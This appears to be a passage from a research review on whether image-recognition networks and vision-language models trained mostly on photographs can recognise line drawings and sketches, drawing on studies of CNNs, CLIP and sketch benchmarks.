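Neither hypothesis by itself implies that every photograph-trained network should understand drawings. The predictions depend on what the network has learned.

| Test | Lines-as-edges | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising a drawing | Success, if later layers treat lines and edges alike | Success, if the network understands shape in photographs well enough |
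| Comparing internal responses | Drawing resembles a photograph with edges in the same places | Drawing resembles a headlamp image of the same object |
| Reversing black and white | Little change in layers that ignore which side is lighter | Change in responses related to lighting or material |

Researchers have tested recognition most often. Biscione and colleagues summarise earlier work as showing that networks need training on line drawings to recognise them as well as people do. If the lines-as-edges explanation is right, failures without that training would show that edge filters, which CNNs commonly have, are not enough. A network may lack the later stage at which, in people, lines and edges become interchangeable. The CNN that could no longer judge whether contours were closed once the lines' width or colour changed may be an example.

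Hertzmann applies the realism hypothesis to any system that can understand real images, including artificial ones, so it makes a bolder prediction. He reports an informal trial in which a depth network trained on photographs and film gave plausible results for some drawings and poor ones for others. However, a network that identifies animals by their fur may never have learned to understand shape in photographs, so its failure on drawings wouldn't contradict him. Unless researchers check for this understanding separately, he could explain away any failure. They could show a network an image of a white goat lit by a headlamp, then a line drawing traced from that image. If the network recognised only the first image, that would count against the hypothesis. If it recognised neither, that would suggest it couldn't recognise the goat by its shape even in a realistic image.

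Comparisons of internal responses have mostly used ordinary photographs. VGG-16 responded similarly to drawings and photographs in its middle layers, but not near its output. We would expect this if the network shared edge responses between the two kinds of picture but did not carry them through to its decision. We can't tell from this result whether a headlamp image would resemble the drawing more closely in those last layers.

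Brain studies are similarly ambiguous. Walther, Chai and colleagues (2011) used brain scans to identify the kind of scene a person was viewing, both in photographs and in line drawings. *The Spatiotemporal Neural Dynamics of Object Recognition* cites their study among evidence that the brain represents categories similarly for the two kinds of picture. Both hypotheses predict this similarity, so Sayim and Cavanagh cite the study in support of lines-as-edges, and Hertzmann cites it in support of realism.

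In *Scene Representations Conveyed by Cortical Feedback to Early Visual Cortex*, Morgan, Petro and Muckli (2019) scanned people as they looked at partly hidden scenes. Line drawings could describe the activity in the parts of early visual cortex that received no direct input from the scene. Hertzmann predicts that headlamp images would correlate with this activity about as well as drawings do. But signals from other parts of the brain produced this activity, so the study doesn't show that lines on a page trigger edge detectors directly.

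Hertzmann proposes comparing a network's responses to a drawing with its responses to a matching realistic image, but reports no results. A headlamp image alone would not distinguish his hypothesis from the modified version of lines-as-edges, because the drawing resembles that image in both edges and tone. Researchers could add two altered versions of the image, one that keeps the edges but flattens the gradual shading and one that keeps the shading but blurs the edges. If only the edges matter, flattening the shading should make little difference to how similar the network's responses to the image and the drawing are.

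The contrast between black and white lines needs a similar control. Hertzmann describes the neon glow but gives no measurements of it. One could train a linear probe to distinguish headlamp lighting from rim lighting using a network's responses to realistic images, then apply the probe to drawings. The realism hypothesis predicts that the probe will classify black lines on white as headlamp lighting and white lines on black as rim lighting. But the probe could produce this result just by detecting whether an image is mostly bright or mostly dark. To rule this out, both the training images and the drawings would need the same average brightness under the two conditions. The drawings could, for example, use dark or light lines on backgrounds of slightly different greys.

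## Outlines and sketches shown to networks trained on photographs

The simplest way to check whether lines can stand in for edges is to test whether a photograph-trained network can classify a drawing. The best-known results come from Baker and colleagues, who tested two CNNs that are now old: AlexNet, which started the boom in deep networks in 2012, and VGG-19, a deeper network that soon outperformed it. Both were trained on ImageNet and gave a probability to each of 1,000 classes, so a uniform guess would give each class 0.1%. The table counts the pictures for which the correct label was a network's most probable label or among its five most probable.

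| Pictures | Number | VGG-19, first choice | VGG-19, top five | AlexNet, top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouettes filled with another object's texture | 40 | 5 | 8 | Not tested |
| Glass figurines | 20 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Outlines | 40 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Black silhouettes on white | 40 | 12 | 20 | 15 |

### Borrowed textures, glass and outlines

The filled silhouettes included a teapot with the surface of a golf ball and a camel with a zebra's stripes. In the table's first row, a label is correct if it matched the shape. VGG-19's top label matched the texture for four more pictures and matched neither shape nor texture for the remaining 31. For example, its top three labels for an aeroplane filled with otter fur were "hatchet", "nail" and "hook".

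Shape mattered more for manufactured objects than for animals. The shape's label was among VGG-19's top five for seven of the 20 manufactured objects but only one of the 20 animals. The network gave the texture's label a higher probability than the shape's for 17 of the animals and six of the manufactured objects. Baker and colleagues suggest that texture is a better guide to animals because one leopard's coat looks much like another's, while a sofa can have any pattern. They also suggest that an animal's outline changes with its pose, and that a small part such as the claw of a hammer can identify a tool, whereas many animals have similar legs and ears.

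Glass figurines keep an object's solid form but replace its normal surface with transparency and reflections. VGG-19's top label was "web site" for a glass goose and "can opener" for a glass polar bear. It correctly labeled only a shark and a grand piano. The researchers then tested five more glass pianos, and VGG-19 mislabeled all of them, so some detail of the first piano probably produced the right label.

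The outlines were thin black lines on white, with no misleading surface. People easily named all of them. VGG-19 succeeded on two of the 40, a beer bottle and a coffee mug, for which the researchers accepted "wine bottle" and "cup", though its first choice for the mug was "sunglass". Its top five choices included "envelope" for 19 outlines and "corkscrew" for 15.

The shapes may still have slightly affected the probabilities, though any effect was far too small to produce correct answers. The right label ranked 328th out of 1,000 on average, while a random order would put it near 500th. Baker and colleagues also compared the right label's probability with the average for 19 other labels of the same kind. It was higher for 22 of the 40 outlines, which they treat as no better than chance. But chance is probably below half here. A few labels usually have most of the probability and pull the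 average up, so a randomly chosen label would fall below it more often than not.

### Why silhouettes did better than outlines

The choice of objects can't explain the gap, because VGG-19 recognised only three of the 40 silhouettes after the researchers reduced them to outlines.

One likely reason the network could recognise black silhouettes is that some training photographs resembled them, since an object photographed against a bright sky or a sunset can look almost black. Baker and colleagues tested the effect of colour by recolouring the silhouettes without changing their shapes. The number recognised fell from 20 to nine with red silhouettes on white, and to seven with white silhouettes on black. When the cannon was red, "fire engine" entered the network's top five labels for it.

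Another possible reason is that a silhouette, like a photographed object, has a single edge at its boundary and a fill that sets it apart from the background, while a drawn line has two edges and the same white on both sides. People assign a contour to the nearer of the two regions it separates (border ownership), so they see a closed outline as the border of a solid object. VGG-19 mislabeled some outlines as "hook" or "safety pin", as if the line itself were a bent wire.

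The backlighting explanation probably accounts for more of the difference. Red and white silhouettes also have a single edge and a filled interior, yet VGG-19 recognised only a few more of them than of the outlines. Baker and colleagues also note that silhouettes have no inner contours to compete with the boundary. This helps to explain why the network recognised silhouettes better than glass figurines, but not why it recognised them better than outlines, which had no inner contours either.

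In an earlier study by Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck, networks had recognised drawings with more surface detail much more often. According to Baker and colleagues, those networks recognised 80% to 90% of coloured-in line drawings, around 70% of the same drawings without colour, and about 40% of black silhouettes. A high score on drawings can therefore depend heavily on colour and shading.

### Rearranged parts and jagged edges

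Some of VGG-19's mistakes suggested that it was using short pieces of contour. One silhouette showed a bear whose curves had been simplified into mostly straight segments. People saw a bear, but VGG-19's labels included "warplane" and "studio couch", both objects with straight edges.

To test this idea, Baker and colleagues took six silhouettes that VGG-19 recognised, including a camel, a hammer and a violin. They rearranged each object's parts, which kept most of the local curves but destroyed the overall shape. Ten students who saw the rearranged objects for one second named about 28% of them. VGG-19's top five labels still included the right one for five of the six objects, and "sweatshirt" for the sixth, a shirt. But the probability it gave the right label was on average 2.26 times higher for the intact silhouettes.

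The researchers then did the reverse, adding small sawteeth to the borders of the original six silhouettes without changing their overall shape. Another ten students named 92% of these after one second. VGG-19 didn't have the right label in its top five for any of them.

VGG-19 clearly used contour information, since a silhouette contains little else. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that the network used nearby curves and corners more than their arrangement, but it tested only six objects, all chosen because the network already recognised them. The sawteeth removed smooth curves, but they may also have acted as evidence of fur, since VGG-19's answers often included poodles and curly-coated retrievers. Later studies have tested local and global shape with many more images.

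### Drawings of the same objects as the photographs

Baker and colleagues had no photographs of the same objects for comparison, and they looked only at the networks' final answers. Singer and colleagues used a photograph, a drawing and a sketch of each of their 42 objects, and they looked at more than the network's final answers. They also retrained the network in two ways.

| | Photographs | Drawings | Sketches |
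|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 trained on ImageNet photographs | 79% | 14% | 2% |
| VGG-16 trained on stylised photographs | 79% | 50% | 14% |
| VGG-16 with its late layers fine-tuned on drawings | 86% | 79% | 21% |
| People | 97% | 96% | 90% |

With 42 objects, the first row amounts to about 33 photographs, six drawings and one sketch identified correctly. These figures count only first choices, but the scoring was otherwise lenient. For example, any breed counted as correct for a picture of a dog.

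A wrong label could arise at any stage. The network might fail to detect the drawing's lines, or it might process them well for several layers and go wrong only at the end. To find out, the researchers used representational similarity analysis, which compares how a network arranges one set of pictures with how it arranges another. It works as follows:

1. Choose a layer and record its activations for each of the 42 photographs, which gives one long list of numbers per photograph.
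2. For every pair of photographs, compute the dissimilarity 1 − r, where r is the correlation between their two lists. Similar activity gives a value near 0. With 42 objects, there are 861 pairs.
3. Do the same for the 42 drawings.
4. Rank the 861 pairs of photographs from most to least similar, rank the pairs of drawings in the same way, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

Here is an example with three objects and invented dissimilarities:

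| Pair | Photographs | Drawings |
|---|---|---|
| Goat and sheep | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Sheep and hammer | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Goat and hammer | 0.9 | 0.8 |

None of the numbers match, but their order is the same in both columns, so the rank correlation is 1. The method doesn't compare the drawn goat directly with the photographed goat, so the correlation could be perfect even if all the drawings produced activity quite unlike that of the photographs. Similarly, two maps can show the same arrangement of towns on different parts of the page.

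Photographs and drawings had dissimilar arrangements in the raw pixels. The correlation between these arrangements rose through the network to the fourth of its five pooling layers, then fell sharply towards the output. The correlation between sketches and photographs followed the same pattern but was lower, approaching zero in the last layer before the output. Drawings and sketches, however, remained similar to each other throughout the network.

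Training explains only part of the rise. When Singer and colleagues repeated the analysis on an untrained VGG-16 with random weights, the arrangements of photographs and drawings also became more alike up to the fourth pooling layer. Passing images through many layers of small filters seems to make the arrangements more similar even when the filters are arbitrary. Training increased the similarity further in some of the early layers. The late fall appeared only in the trained network, so learning to classify photographs must have caused it.

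### Shape information that the classifier does not use

Singer and colleagues found that the late layers still represented systematic differences between drawings. In every layer they examined from the fourth pooling layer onwards, a linear probe of the activations for drawings could tell man-made objects from natural ones at better than chance. They also asked 742 people to pick the odd one out of three objects, and used the answers to measure how similar the objects seemed to people. The similarities between the network's activations for the drawings correlated with these human similarities, including in the last layers.

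A probe fitted to photographs did no better than chance on drawings in any layer, even the fourth pooling layer, where the arrangements were most alike. A probe fitted to drawings did work on sketches, so the network kept information about drawn objects in a form that a probe fitted to photographs couldn't use. With so few objects, though, the test could have missed a weak effect.

In one retraining experiment, the researchers left everything up to the fourth pooling layer unchanged and trained only the later layers on the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch. Accuracy on the 42 drawings rose from 14% to 79%. The unchanged layers must already have preserved enough information to tell most of the drawings apart, because the later layers received no other input.

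The other version had learned from stylised photographs, whose surface appearance a program had changed so that shape was a better guide to the label than texture. This network named half the drawings, and the similarity between photographs and drawings fell less in its late layers. These results support the view that dependence on texture was part of the problem. Neither version improved significantly on sketches, perhaps because ImageNet-Sketch contains mostly detailed drawings or because distorted sketches can't be recognised without the overall arrangement of their parts.

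Earlier researchers had disagreed about whether CNNs can generalise to drawings. Some found that the networks misclassified drawings, while others found that drawings and photographs had similar internal representations. Both findings can be true of the same network. VGG-16's middle layers encode information about drawn shapes, but its later layers don't turn that information into the right label because they learned which features predict labels in photographs.

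This is consistent with the claim that such networks ignore global shape. The middle layers may hold only short pieces of contour, which could be enough to tell 42 objects apart after retraining. The successful readout from the original network also made only a coarse distinction, between man-made and natural objects.

### Whether the strokes are simply unfamiliar

Photographic training sets contain few images of thin strokes on a blank page, so a network trained on them may fail on line drawings because the style is new, regardless of how well it can use shape.

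Blank backgrounds alone don't cause the failure. VGG-19 recognised half of the black silhouettes on white. Singer and colleagues cut out the objects in their photographs and placed every picture on plain grey, and VGG-16 still named 79% of the photographs.

The unfamiliarity of thin strokes is harder to rule out as a cause of the errors. Reducing the silhouettes to outlines changed little apart from the fill, yet recognition almost disappeared, and the frequent "envelope" answers suggest that the look of the page influenced the label. However, training on stylised photographs, without any line drawings, raised the number of drawings recognised from about six to 21. If unfamiliar strokes had been the only problem, weakening the link between texture and label should have helped much less. But the stylised images may also have made the network more tolerant of unusual surfaces in general, so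 the result doesn't rule out unfamiliarity as a partial cause.

Lamb, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *SketchTransfer*, came closer to testing familiarity by itself. They trained networks on labelled 32-by-32-pixel photographs from CIFAR-10, and also gave some of the networks unlabelled doodles from QuickDraw, whose contributors had 20 seconds for each drawing. A network could become familiar with the look of the doodles without learning what they showed. The best method trained the network to produce similar internal activity for photographs and sketches.

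That method reached 59% accuracy on sketches from nine classes, compared with 11% for guessing and 87% for a network trained on labelled sketches. Networks trained only on photographs did best with planes, trucks and ships, much as VGG-19 did better with manufactured objects. Adding unlabelled sketches to the training helped most with birds, cats, dogs, frogs and horses.

Familiarity with the style helps but doesn't close the gap. The remaining 28 points can't all be due to poor use of contours, because labelled sketches also teach the conventions of doodling. For instance, many people draw only an animal's face, and Lamb and colleagues note that ear shape is then often the only clear difference between a cat and a dog. The photographs are also only 32 by 32 pixels, so they contain little detail.

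Singer and colleagues fine-tuned on drawings from all 1,000 ImageNet classes, so their result can't separate familiarity with strokes from learning what each drawn object looks like. A stronger test would fine-tune a network on drawings of half its classes and then test it on drawings of the other half. If the network had only needed to get used to thin strokes, its accuracy should improve on both halves.

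Even if the networks failed only because outlines were unfamiliar to them, they would still differ from people, since the boy in Hochberg and Brooks's study named outline drawings despite having very little experience of pictures.

### Newer networks on ImageNet-Sketch

AlexNet and VGG are poor guides to what current designs learn from photographs. The usual test for newer networks is ImageNet-Sketch. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019) created it in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* to test how well networks classify images when the colour and texture of small patches no longer reveal the class. The set matches ImageNet's validation photographs in classes and size.

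*TailProp* (2026), which proposed a new network design, took classifiers trained on the standard 1,000-class version of ImageNet and tested them on the drawings without fine-tuning, counting only their first choice. *ConceptScope* (2025) used the set to compare 34 networks trained on ImageNet, from VGG-11 to vision transformers and recent CNNs.

*Activation-Free Backbones for Image Recognition* (2026) reports that CPolyNeXt-B, a new CNN with 40 million adjustable weights, scored 40.0% at naming drawings, and ConvFormer-B36, an earlier CNN with 100 million, scored 39.5%. Guessing would give 0.1%. Neither network was fine-tuned for the test. Networks of this type usually learn from ImageNet alone, and if these two did, then a network can learn enough from photographs to name many drawings.

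Networks trained on photographs still classify drawings far less accurately than they would after a little training on drawings. After Singer and colleagues fine-tuned VGG-16's late layers on ImageNet-Sketch, it correctly classified 66% of 2,000 validation images. That figure could be somewhat inflated if the validation images included near-copies of training drawings. Even so, this 2014 design scored well above much newer ones that apparently had no training on drawings.

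A score of 40% also doesn't measure how much a network relies on contours. Some of the drawings contain shading or strokes that represent fur, which a network could use instead of the outline. A network that does use the outline could still choose the wrong class, because ImageNet has separate classes for many breeds of dog, some of which a person might confuse in a line drawing too. And the score can't be compared directly with VGG-16's 14% on the 42 drawings, where any breed counted as a dog.

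### Newer networks on the MindSet drawings

The MindSet toolbox provides a more controlled test, with simpler pictures and several versions of each drawing. Biscione and colleagues took one line drawing from each of 36 ImageNet classes and showed it as white strokes on black. In other versions, they replaced the lines with dots, or removed the outline and filled the object's shape with repeated letters, symbols or short strokes. They also included silhouettes.

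The study tested 15 networks, most of them chosen because they score highly on Brain-Score, a benchmark of how well networks predict brain activity and human behaviour. Four were trained only on the standard ImageNet photographs: two CNNs (ResNet-50 and ResNet-101) and two sizes of DeiT, a vision transformer designed to learn from less data. Several of the others were also trained on web images.

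The networks did best on the plain line drawings and silhouettes, but even with five guesses per picture they recognised far fewer than people did, who recognised well over 90% of them. The gap grew when dots or filled patterns replaced the lines, while people still recognised more than 90% of the pictures.

The lines were white on black, so the networks can't have failed merely by classifying a white page as an envelope. But white strokes on black may be just as unlike the training photographs as black strokes on white, and VGG-19 had classified white silhouettes less accurately than black ones. Each class also had only one drawing, so a single unusual drawing can shift a network's score by about three percentage points.

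In the pictures filled with letters, unlike ordinary drawings, every letter has its own edges and the object's boundary is only the place where the letters stop. A network with the later stage that Sayim and Cavanagh describe, which responds to a contour whatever defines it, should find these boundaries. But a network that can't name the intact drawing may fail on the other versions for the same reason, so its failure there doesn't show that it can't join dots or find the edge of a pattern. A fairer measure would include only the objects that each network recognised from unbroken lines.

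## Sketches shown to models trained on web images and text

ImageNet contains few drawings, so a CNN trained on it mostly applies what it learned from photographs when it recognises a drawing. CLIP and similar models learned from images collected across the web, where a picture captioned "a cat" may be a photograph, a cartoon or a pencil sketch. If such a model recognises a drawn cat, it may have learned to do so from other drawings of cats. Its success therefore doesn't show that it treats a drawn line like an edge in a photograph.

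### Drawings in the training data

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, estimated how common drawings are in LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million web images with captions. They first removed near-duplicates, which left about 200 million images, and labelled 19,000 of these by hand. They labelled an image natural if it kept fine texture, as a photograph does, and a rendition if its textures were flat or simplified, as in most sketches, paintings and graphics. A third label covered ambiguous images, such as collages and pages of text. They then trained classifiers on 13,000 of the labelled images and used them to sort the whole collection.

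At their strictest setting, the classifiers marked 7.9% of the collection (about 16 million images) as renditions, compared with 0.4% of ImageNet's training set (about 5,000 images). At their normal setting, they marked 13.9% of the collection and 1.2% of ImageNet's training set (about 15,000 images). Networks trained on ImageNet have therefore seen a few drawings, but these seem to make little difference. The researchers trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with and without the images that their classifier did not accept as natural, and found no significant difference in accuracy on photographs or renditions.

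### Training CLIP without drawings

Earlier work by some of the same researchers removed near-copies of test images from CLIP's training data, and CLIP still did well on drawings. But at least 11 million renditions remained in the data. Removing near-copies can leave in a drawing of the same kind of animal in a different pose, such as another cat, and a model can still learn from it how people draw cats.

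The 2024 experiment filtered drawings and other renditions out of the training data. The researchers kept only images that their classifier marked as natural, using a threshold strict enough that 98% of the images it marked as natural in a labelled set were natural. They trained a CLIP model from scratch on the remaining 57 million images, and trained others on the same number of images with renditions included. They also removed stray photographs from the test sets of drawings. Of 1,000 ImageNet-Sketch images they labelled by hand, 49 were natural and 14 were ambiguous.

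| Training images, about 57 million in each case | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of the web collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million natural images and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

The model lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions when a filter removed them from its training data, while its accuracy on natural images rose slightly. Replacing 13 million natural images with clear renditions restored the lost accuracy, so the loss came mostly from the missing renditions rather than from the many ambiguous images the filter had also discarded.

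The researchers didn't match the objects in the two training sets, so removing the drawings could also have removed some kinds of object. This can't explain much of the fall, because the model trained on natural images could still name the objects in natural images.

The accuracy of 17.8% is still far above the less than 1% expected from guessing, so some of what the model learned from photographs carried over. In another experiment, the researchers added renditions to training sets with different numbers of natural images. Models trained on more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions. Photographs seem to teach features that help with drawings, but a model learns drawings much more efficiently from drawings. On a separate set of labelled images, about 5% of those the filter accepted as natural were not, so some of the remaining accuracy may come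 from drawings it missed.

The percentages for renditions are averages over seven test sets that include paintings and clip art as well as sketches, so they don't measure line drawings alone. For ImageNet-Sketch, the researchers compared models by their accuracy on drawings, given their accuracy on photographs. By this measure, the CLIP model trained on natural images was much closer to CNNs trained on ImageNet than to a CLIP model trained on renditions.

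The loss was about as large with 4 million training images as with 57 million, so Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect it to persist with more images. That is plausible, but the largest CLIP-type models learned from billions of images, and this experiment can't show how well they would handle sketches if trained only on photographs.

### CLIP-type models on ImageNet-Sketch

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* that a common version of CLIP, with a mid-sized vision transformer, correctly classifies 46.1% of the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch and 66.7% of ImageNet's photographs in zero-shot tests. Its score on the drawings is only six points higher than that of CPolyNeXt-B, the CNN apparently trained on ImageNet alone. However, CPolyNeXt-B was built for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, whereas CLIP had no training for the task.

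Huang and colleagues also tested more than 20 methods that adjust CLIP or its predictions while it classifies unlabelled test images. The best method, which estimates how common each class is among the test images, raised accuracy on the drawings to 52.1%. Another lowered it to 35.8%, so adjusting to drawings in this way doesn't reliably help.

Larger models do much better. *Perception Encoder* (2025) lists EVA 18B+, a CLIP-type model with 17.5 billion weights trained on 2 billion images, at 74.3% on the drawings and 83.9% on ImageNet photographs. That gap is about 10 points, compared with 21 for the smaller CLIP. *Perception Encoder* also introduces a new model and claims that it beats all others of this type in zero-shot tests, including on the average over a group of ImageNet variants that includes the drawings.

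Given the filtering experiment, we can't conclude that the smaller gap comes from better transfer from photographs. A larger collection contains more drawings, and a larger network can learn more from them.

### Sketches drawn in four to 32 seconds

ImageNet-Sketch doesn't control how much detail each picture contains. To vary the detail in *SEVA*, Mukherjee, Huey and colleagues (2023) gave more than 5,000 people a photograph and a label, and allowed each person 4, 8, 16 or 32 seconds per sketch. The participants drew about 90,000 sketches of 128 kinds of object. Another group of 1,709 people named about 8,000 of the sketches, choosing from 1,854 labels and giving up to five guesses per sketch.

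*SEA* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) later used sketches of six of these objects to test a score for how efficiently a sketch conveys its subject. The score rises when a CLIP-type classifier is confident about the object even though the sketch shows few of its typical parts. The score's two components, the classifier's confidence and the typical parts shown, indicate how much the classifier gained from extra drawing time.

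| Drawing time | People's guesses that were right | Classifier's probability for the right class | Typical parts found in the sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 3% | 0.17 | 22% |
| 8 seconds | 8% | 0.37 | 31% |
| 16 seconds | 14% | 0.64 | 40% |
| 32 seconds | 20% | 0.75 | 45% |

The human figures are well below the 90% that people reached on the sketches of Singer and colleagues, but the scoring was much harsher. Every guess counted, so someone who correctly answered "lion" and then added "cat" and "dog" was right only a third of the time. Most participants had also drawn with a mouse or trackpad. Both people and the classifier depended on detail, though the classifier could be fairly confident when a sketch had fewer than half of an object's typical parts. We can't conclude from the columns that the classifier beat people, because they come from different sets of objects and different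 tasks.

Mukherjee and colleagues tested 17 models, most of them trained only on ImageNet, along with CLIP and a few others that had learned from larger collections. For each model, they fitted a linear probe to the activations of its last main block, using labelled sketches, and tested it on other sketches. Because these probes only ever answered with one of the 128 labels, the researchers did not compare raw accuracy with people's. They asked instead whether models and people had trouble with the same sketches, in three ways:

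- *Accuracy*: whether a model did well on the groups of sketches that people named well, such as lions drawn in 8 seconds.
- *Uncertainty*: whether its answers varied most where people's did. The measure was entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of answers that used label i. It is zero if every answer is the same and grows as the answers spread over more labels.
- *Errors*: whether its wrong labels were close in meaning to the right one where people's wrong labels were, as "tiger" is to "lion".

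All the models matched people to some degree, but on all three measures (accuracy, uncertainty and the meaning of errors) even the best agreed with people much less than two groups of people agreed with each other. CLIP was among the most accurate models and among the closest to people. The models differed reliably in how well they matched people on accuracy and uncertainty, but not on the meaning of errors. Some of the gap between models and people may come from the study's design, because people could choose wrong answers from over 1,700 labels that the models never used.

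These 2023 results come from a naming test. Chat models that accept images can also answer questions about a sketch, so researchers can examine where they go wrong. A model might misname the object, misidentify which parts are present, get their positions wrong, or lack information about how people usually draw the object.

### Using a sketch to find an object in a photograph

Gupta, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2025), in *O3SLM*, gave chat models a sketch and a photograph and asked how many objects of the sketched kind the photograph contained. Some photographs came from PixMo-Count, where most pictures show only one kind of object, so a model could ignore the sketch and still do fairly well by counting the objects in the picture. Others came from COCO, where the pictures used show three kinds of object on average.

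| Model | PixMo-Count photographs | COCO photographs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33.6% | 16.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 32.5% | 17.0% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 30.3% | 12.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 17.7% | 4.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 16.0% | 12.1% |
| O3SLM-7B | 43.5% | 31.3% |

The researchers built O3SLM by training LLaVA-1.5 on sketches, photographs and text together. The models without this training lost much of their accuracy on the COCO photographs, where the sketch mattered more. But counting is also harder in a crowded picture, and the study gives no counting scores for the same photographs with the object's name in place of the sketch.

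When LLaVA-1.5-13B had to draw a box around each object, it scored 13.4% if the question named the object in words, but only 3% to 4% if a sketch showed it. After the additional training, O3SLM-13B scored 21.0% with words and 15% to 21% with sketches, depending on the sketch collection. Much of LLaVA's difficulty therefore came from understanding the sketch or connecting it with the photograph, though handling two images at once may also have contributed. Testing the model with a photograph of the object instead of a sketch would help to separate these causes.

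Sparse sketches were not always the hardest. GPT-4o counted correctly in 45.9% of PixMo-Count photographs when the query was a QuickDraw doodle, and in 24.7% when it was a sketch from TU-Berlin, an older collection of generally more complex drawings. The objects and photographs also differed between the two, so the result shows only that other factors can matter more than detail, not that doodles are easier to read.

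In another test, each model had to pick photographs that matched a sketch, from a gallery in which one photograph in 20 was a match. LLaVA-1.5-7B's first choice was right for 11% of the sketches, and O3SLM-7B's for 65%. To train O3SLM-7B, Gupta and colleagues used a program to make millions of sketches from objects in photographs, combining a computed contour drawing with detected edges. They trained the model on 600,000 examples that paired a sketch with a photograph and a description, and on 215,000 further tasks. The model also improved on TU-Berlin sketches, whose style it had not seen in training. LLaVA's design can therefore support the task, but the model hadn't learned it from ordinary web images and captions.

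### Judging which parts are drawn

A model can recognise a sketch of a zebra but misjudge which parts of the animal are drawn. To test this, Park and colleagues built CommonSketch, a set of 23,100 sketches of 300 kinds of object. Twelve volunteers drew them, with 60 to 80 seconds for each sketch. GPT-4o generated lists of the visible parts that people typically draw for each object, such as a zebra's ears, stripes and nostrils. People checked these lists and then marked which parts were present in each sketch. The researchers tested nine models on the same marking task.

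GPT-4o was right 85.5% of the time, followed by Molmo at 81.2%, Qwen2.5-VL at 80.2%, LLaVA at 70.6%, and SmolVLM, a very small model, at 52.6%. The published scores imply that about 65% of the listed parts were present, so a program that always answered "present" would score about 65%. LLaVA did only slightly better than this baseline, and SmolVLM and PaliGemma 2 did worse.

The same scores imply that LLaVA wrongly reported about half of the undrawn parts as present and Molmo about 44%, but GPT-4o only about 10%. A model may report nostrils in a sketch of a zebra because zebras have them, even if it doesn't detect any in the sketch. GPT-4o seems to have relied much more on the picture, though it still missed 17% of the parts that were drawn.

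These misses can't be due to misnaming the object, because GPT-4o had already named everything it was tested on. When Park and colleagues collected the sketches, they had GPT-4o caption each one, and volunteers redrew any sketch whose caption didn't name the object. This screening makes the sketches unusually easy to name and may favour GPT-4o over the other models. Naming remains a problem for sketches that haven't been screened this way. In a comparison of sketch collections, a CLIP-type classifier gave the right class an average probability of 0.86 on CommonSketch, 0.62 on TU-Berlin and 0.29 on QuickDraw, where many doodles are incomplete.

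### Locating parts

*What Sketches Tell Us about LVLMs* (Utintu, Bourouis and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether five open models could locate parts of an object, rather than just detect them, using questions such as where the handle of a cup was. The researchers examined the models' attention heads instead of their answers. Each layer has several heads, and each head computes its own weights for mixing information from the image patches and the words. The researchers picked the three heads that put a lot of weight on the image and concentrated it in a small area, then checked whether that area was the correct one.

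The best model, LLaVA-1.5-13B, put its highest weight inside the correct part for 46% of the questions about single objects, and inside the correct whole object 61% of the time in sketches of scenes. The worst, DeepSeek-VL-7B, scored 23% and 33%. CLIPSeg, a network trained to mark the region a phrase describes, scored 56% and 67%.

The results look better under a more lenient measure, which divides the area shared by the predicted and true regions by the area they cover together and counts a prediction as correct if the result is at least 0.1. By this measure, LLaVA-1.5-13B located 73% of parts and CLIPSeg located 27%. With a threshold of 0.5, the figures were 6% and 12%. The method always marked the fifth of the image with the highest weights, whatever the size of the part, so it could hardly have traced small parts exactly. The heads carry rough information about where a part is, even though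 these models had no special training to locate parts in sketches.

To test whether the model used this information, Utintu and colleagues switched off the three most frequently selected heads in LLaVA-1.5-13B and asked it which side of the sketch a part was on. The model's score for the correct side, relative to the wrong side, fell by 0.118, compared with 0.010 when they switched off three other heads in the same layers. The selected heads therefore affected the answer, but only a little, since the model still chose the correct side about as often as before.

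A preliminary test used photographs converted first to greyscale and then to increasingly sparse sketches. As the pictures became sparser, the weights in the model's attention heads remained almost as concentrated, but increasingly often on the wrong parts.

A separate check revealed a failure like the one on CommonSketch. When the researchers asked about parts that the object doesn't have, the model never answered that the part was missing. For instance, it placed an aeroplane's bell at the top of the wing. Anyone using such a model to locate parts would first need to check that the parts are there.

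### Drawing conventions without the drawing

Utintu and colleagues also tested whether models could identify the order in which people usually draw an object's parts. Over 90% of people draw the parts of an aeroplane or a suitcase in the same order, but fewer than 40% agree on a pig or a house. The researchers gave nine models a finished sketch, the object's name and a list of its parts in random order, then asked for the order in which someone had drawn them. They used sketches of 25 kinds of object, all drawn in the most common order for that kind.

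Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest to the human order, scoring 0.88 for putting pairs of parts in the right sequence. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 0.83, GPT-5 nano 0.81 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B 0.80. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 0.46, no better than a random order. Models tended to agree more with people on objects where people agreed more with each other (average correlation of 0.58 across the nine models).

This might mean that the models had detected the convention in the sketches, so the researchers changed the image and repeated the test with two of the models.

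| Image | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | LLaVA-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| The real sketch | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| A blank canvas | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| No image | 0.83 | 0.51 |

The sketch didn't help at all, so Qwen's language model must have supplied the drawing order from the object's name and the list of parts. This may not be surprising, since a finished sketch contains few clues about which line came first. A model can therefore predict how people draw something without using the sketch. The experiment doesn't test conventions that a viewer needs to understand a picture, such as the rule that a line which stops at another usually belongs to the object behind. The researchers ran the control on only two open models, so Claude, GPT-5 nano and Gemini may have used the image more.

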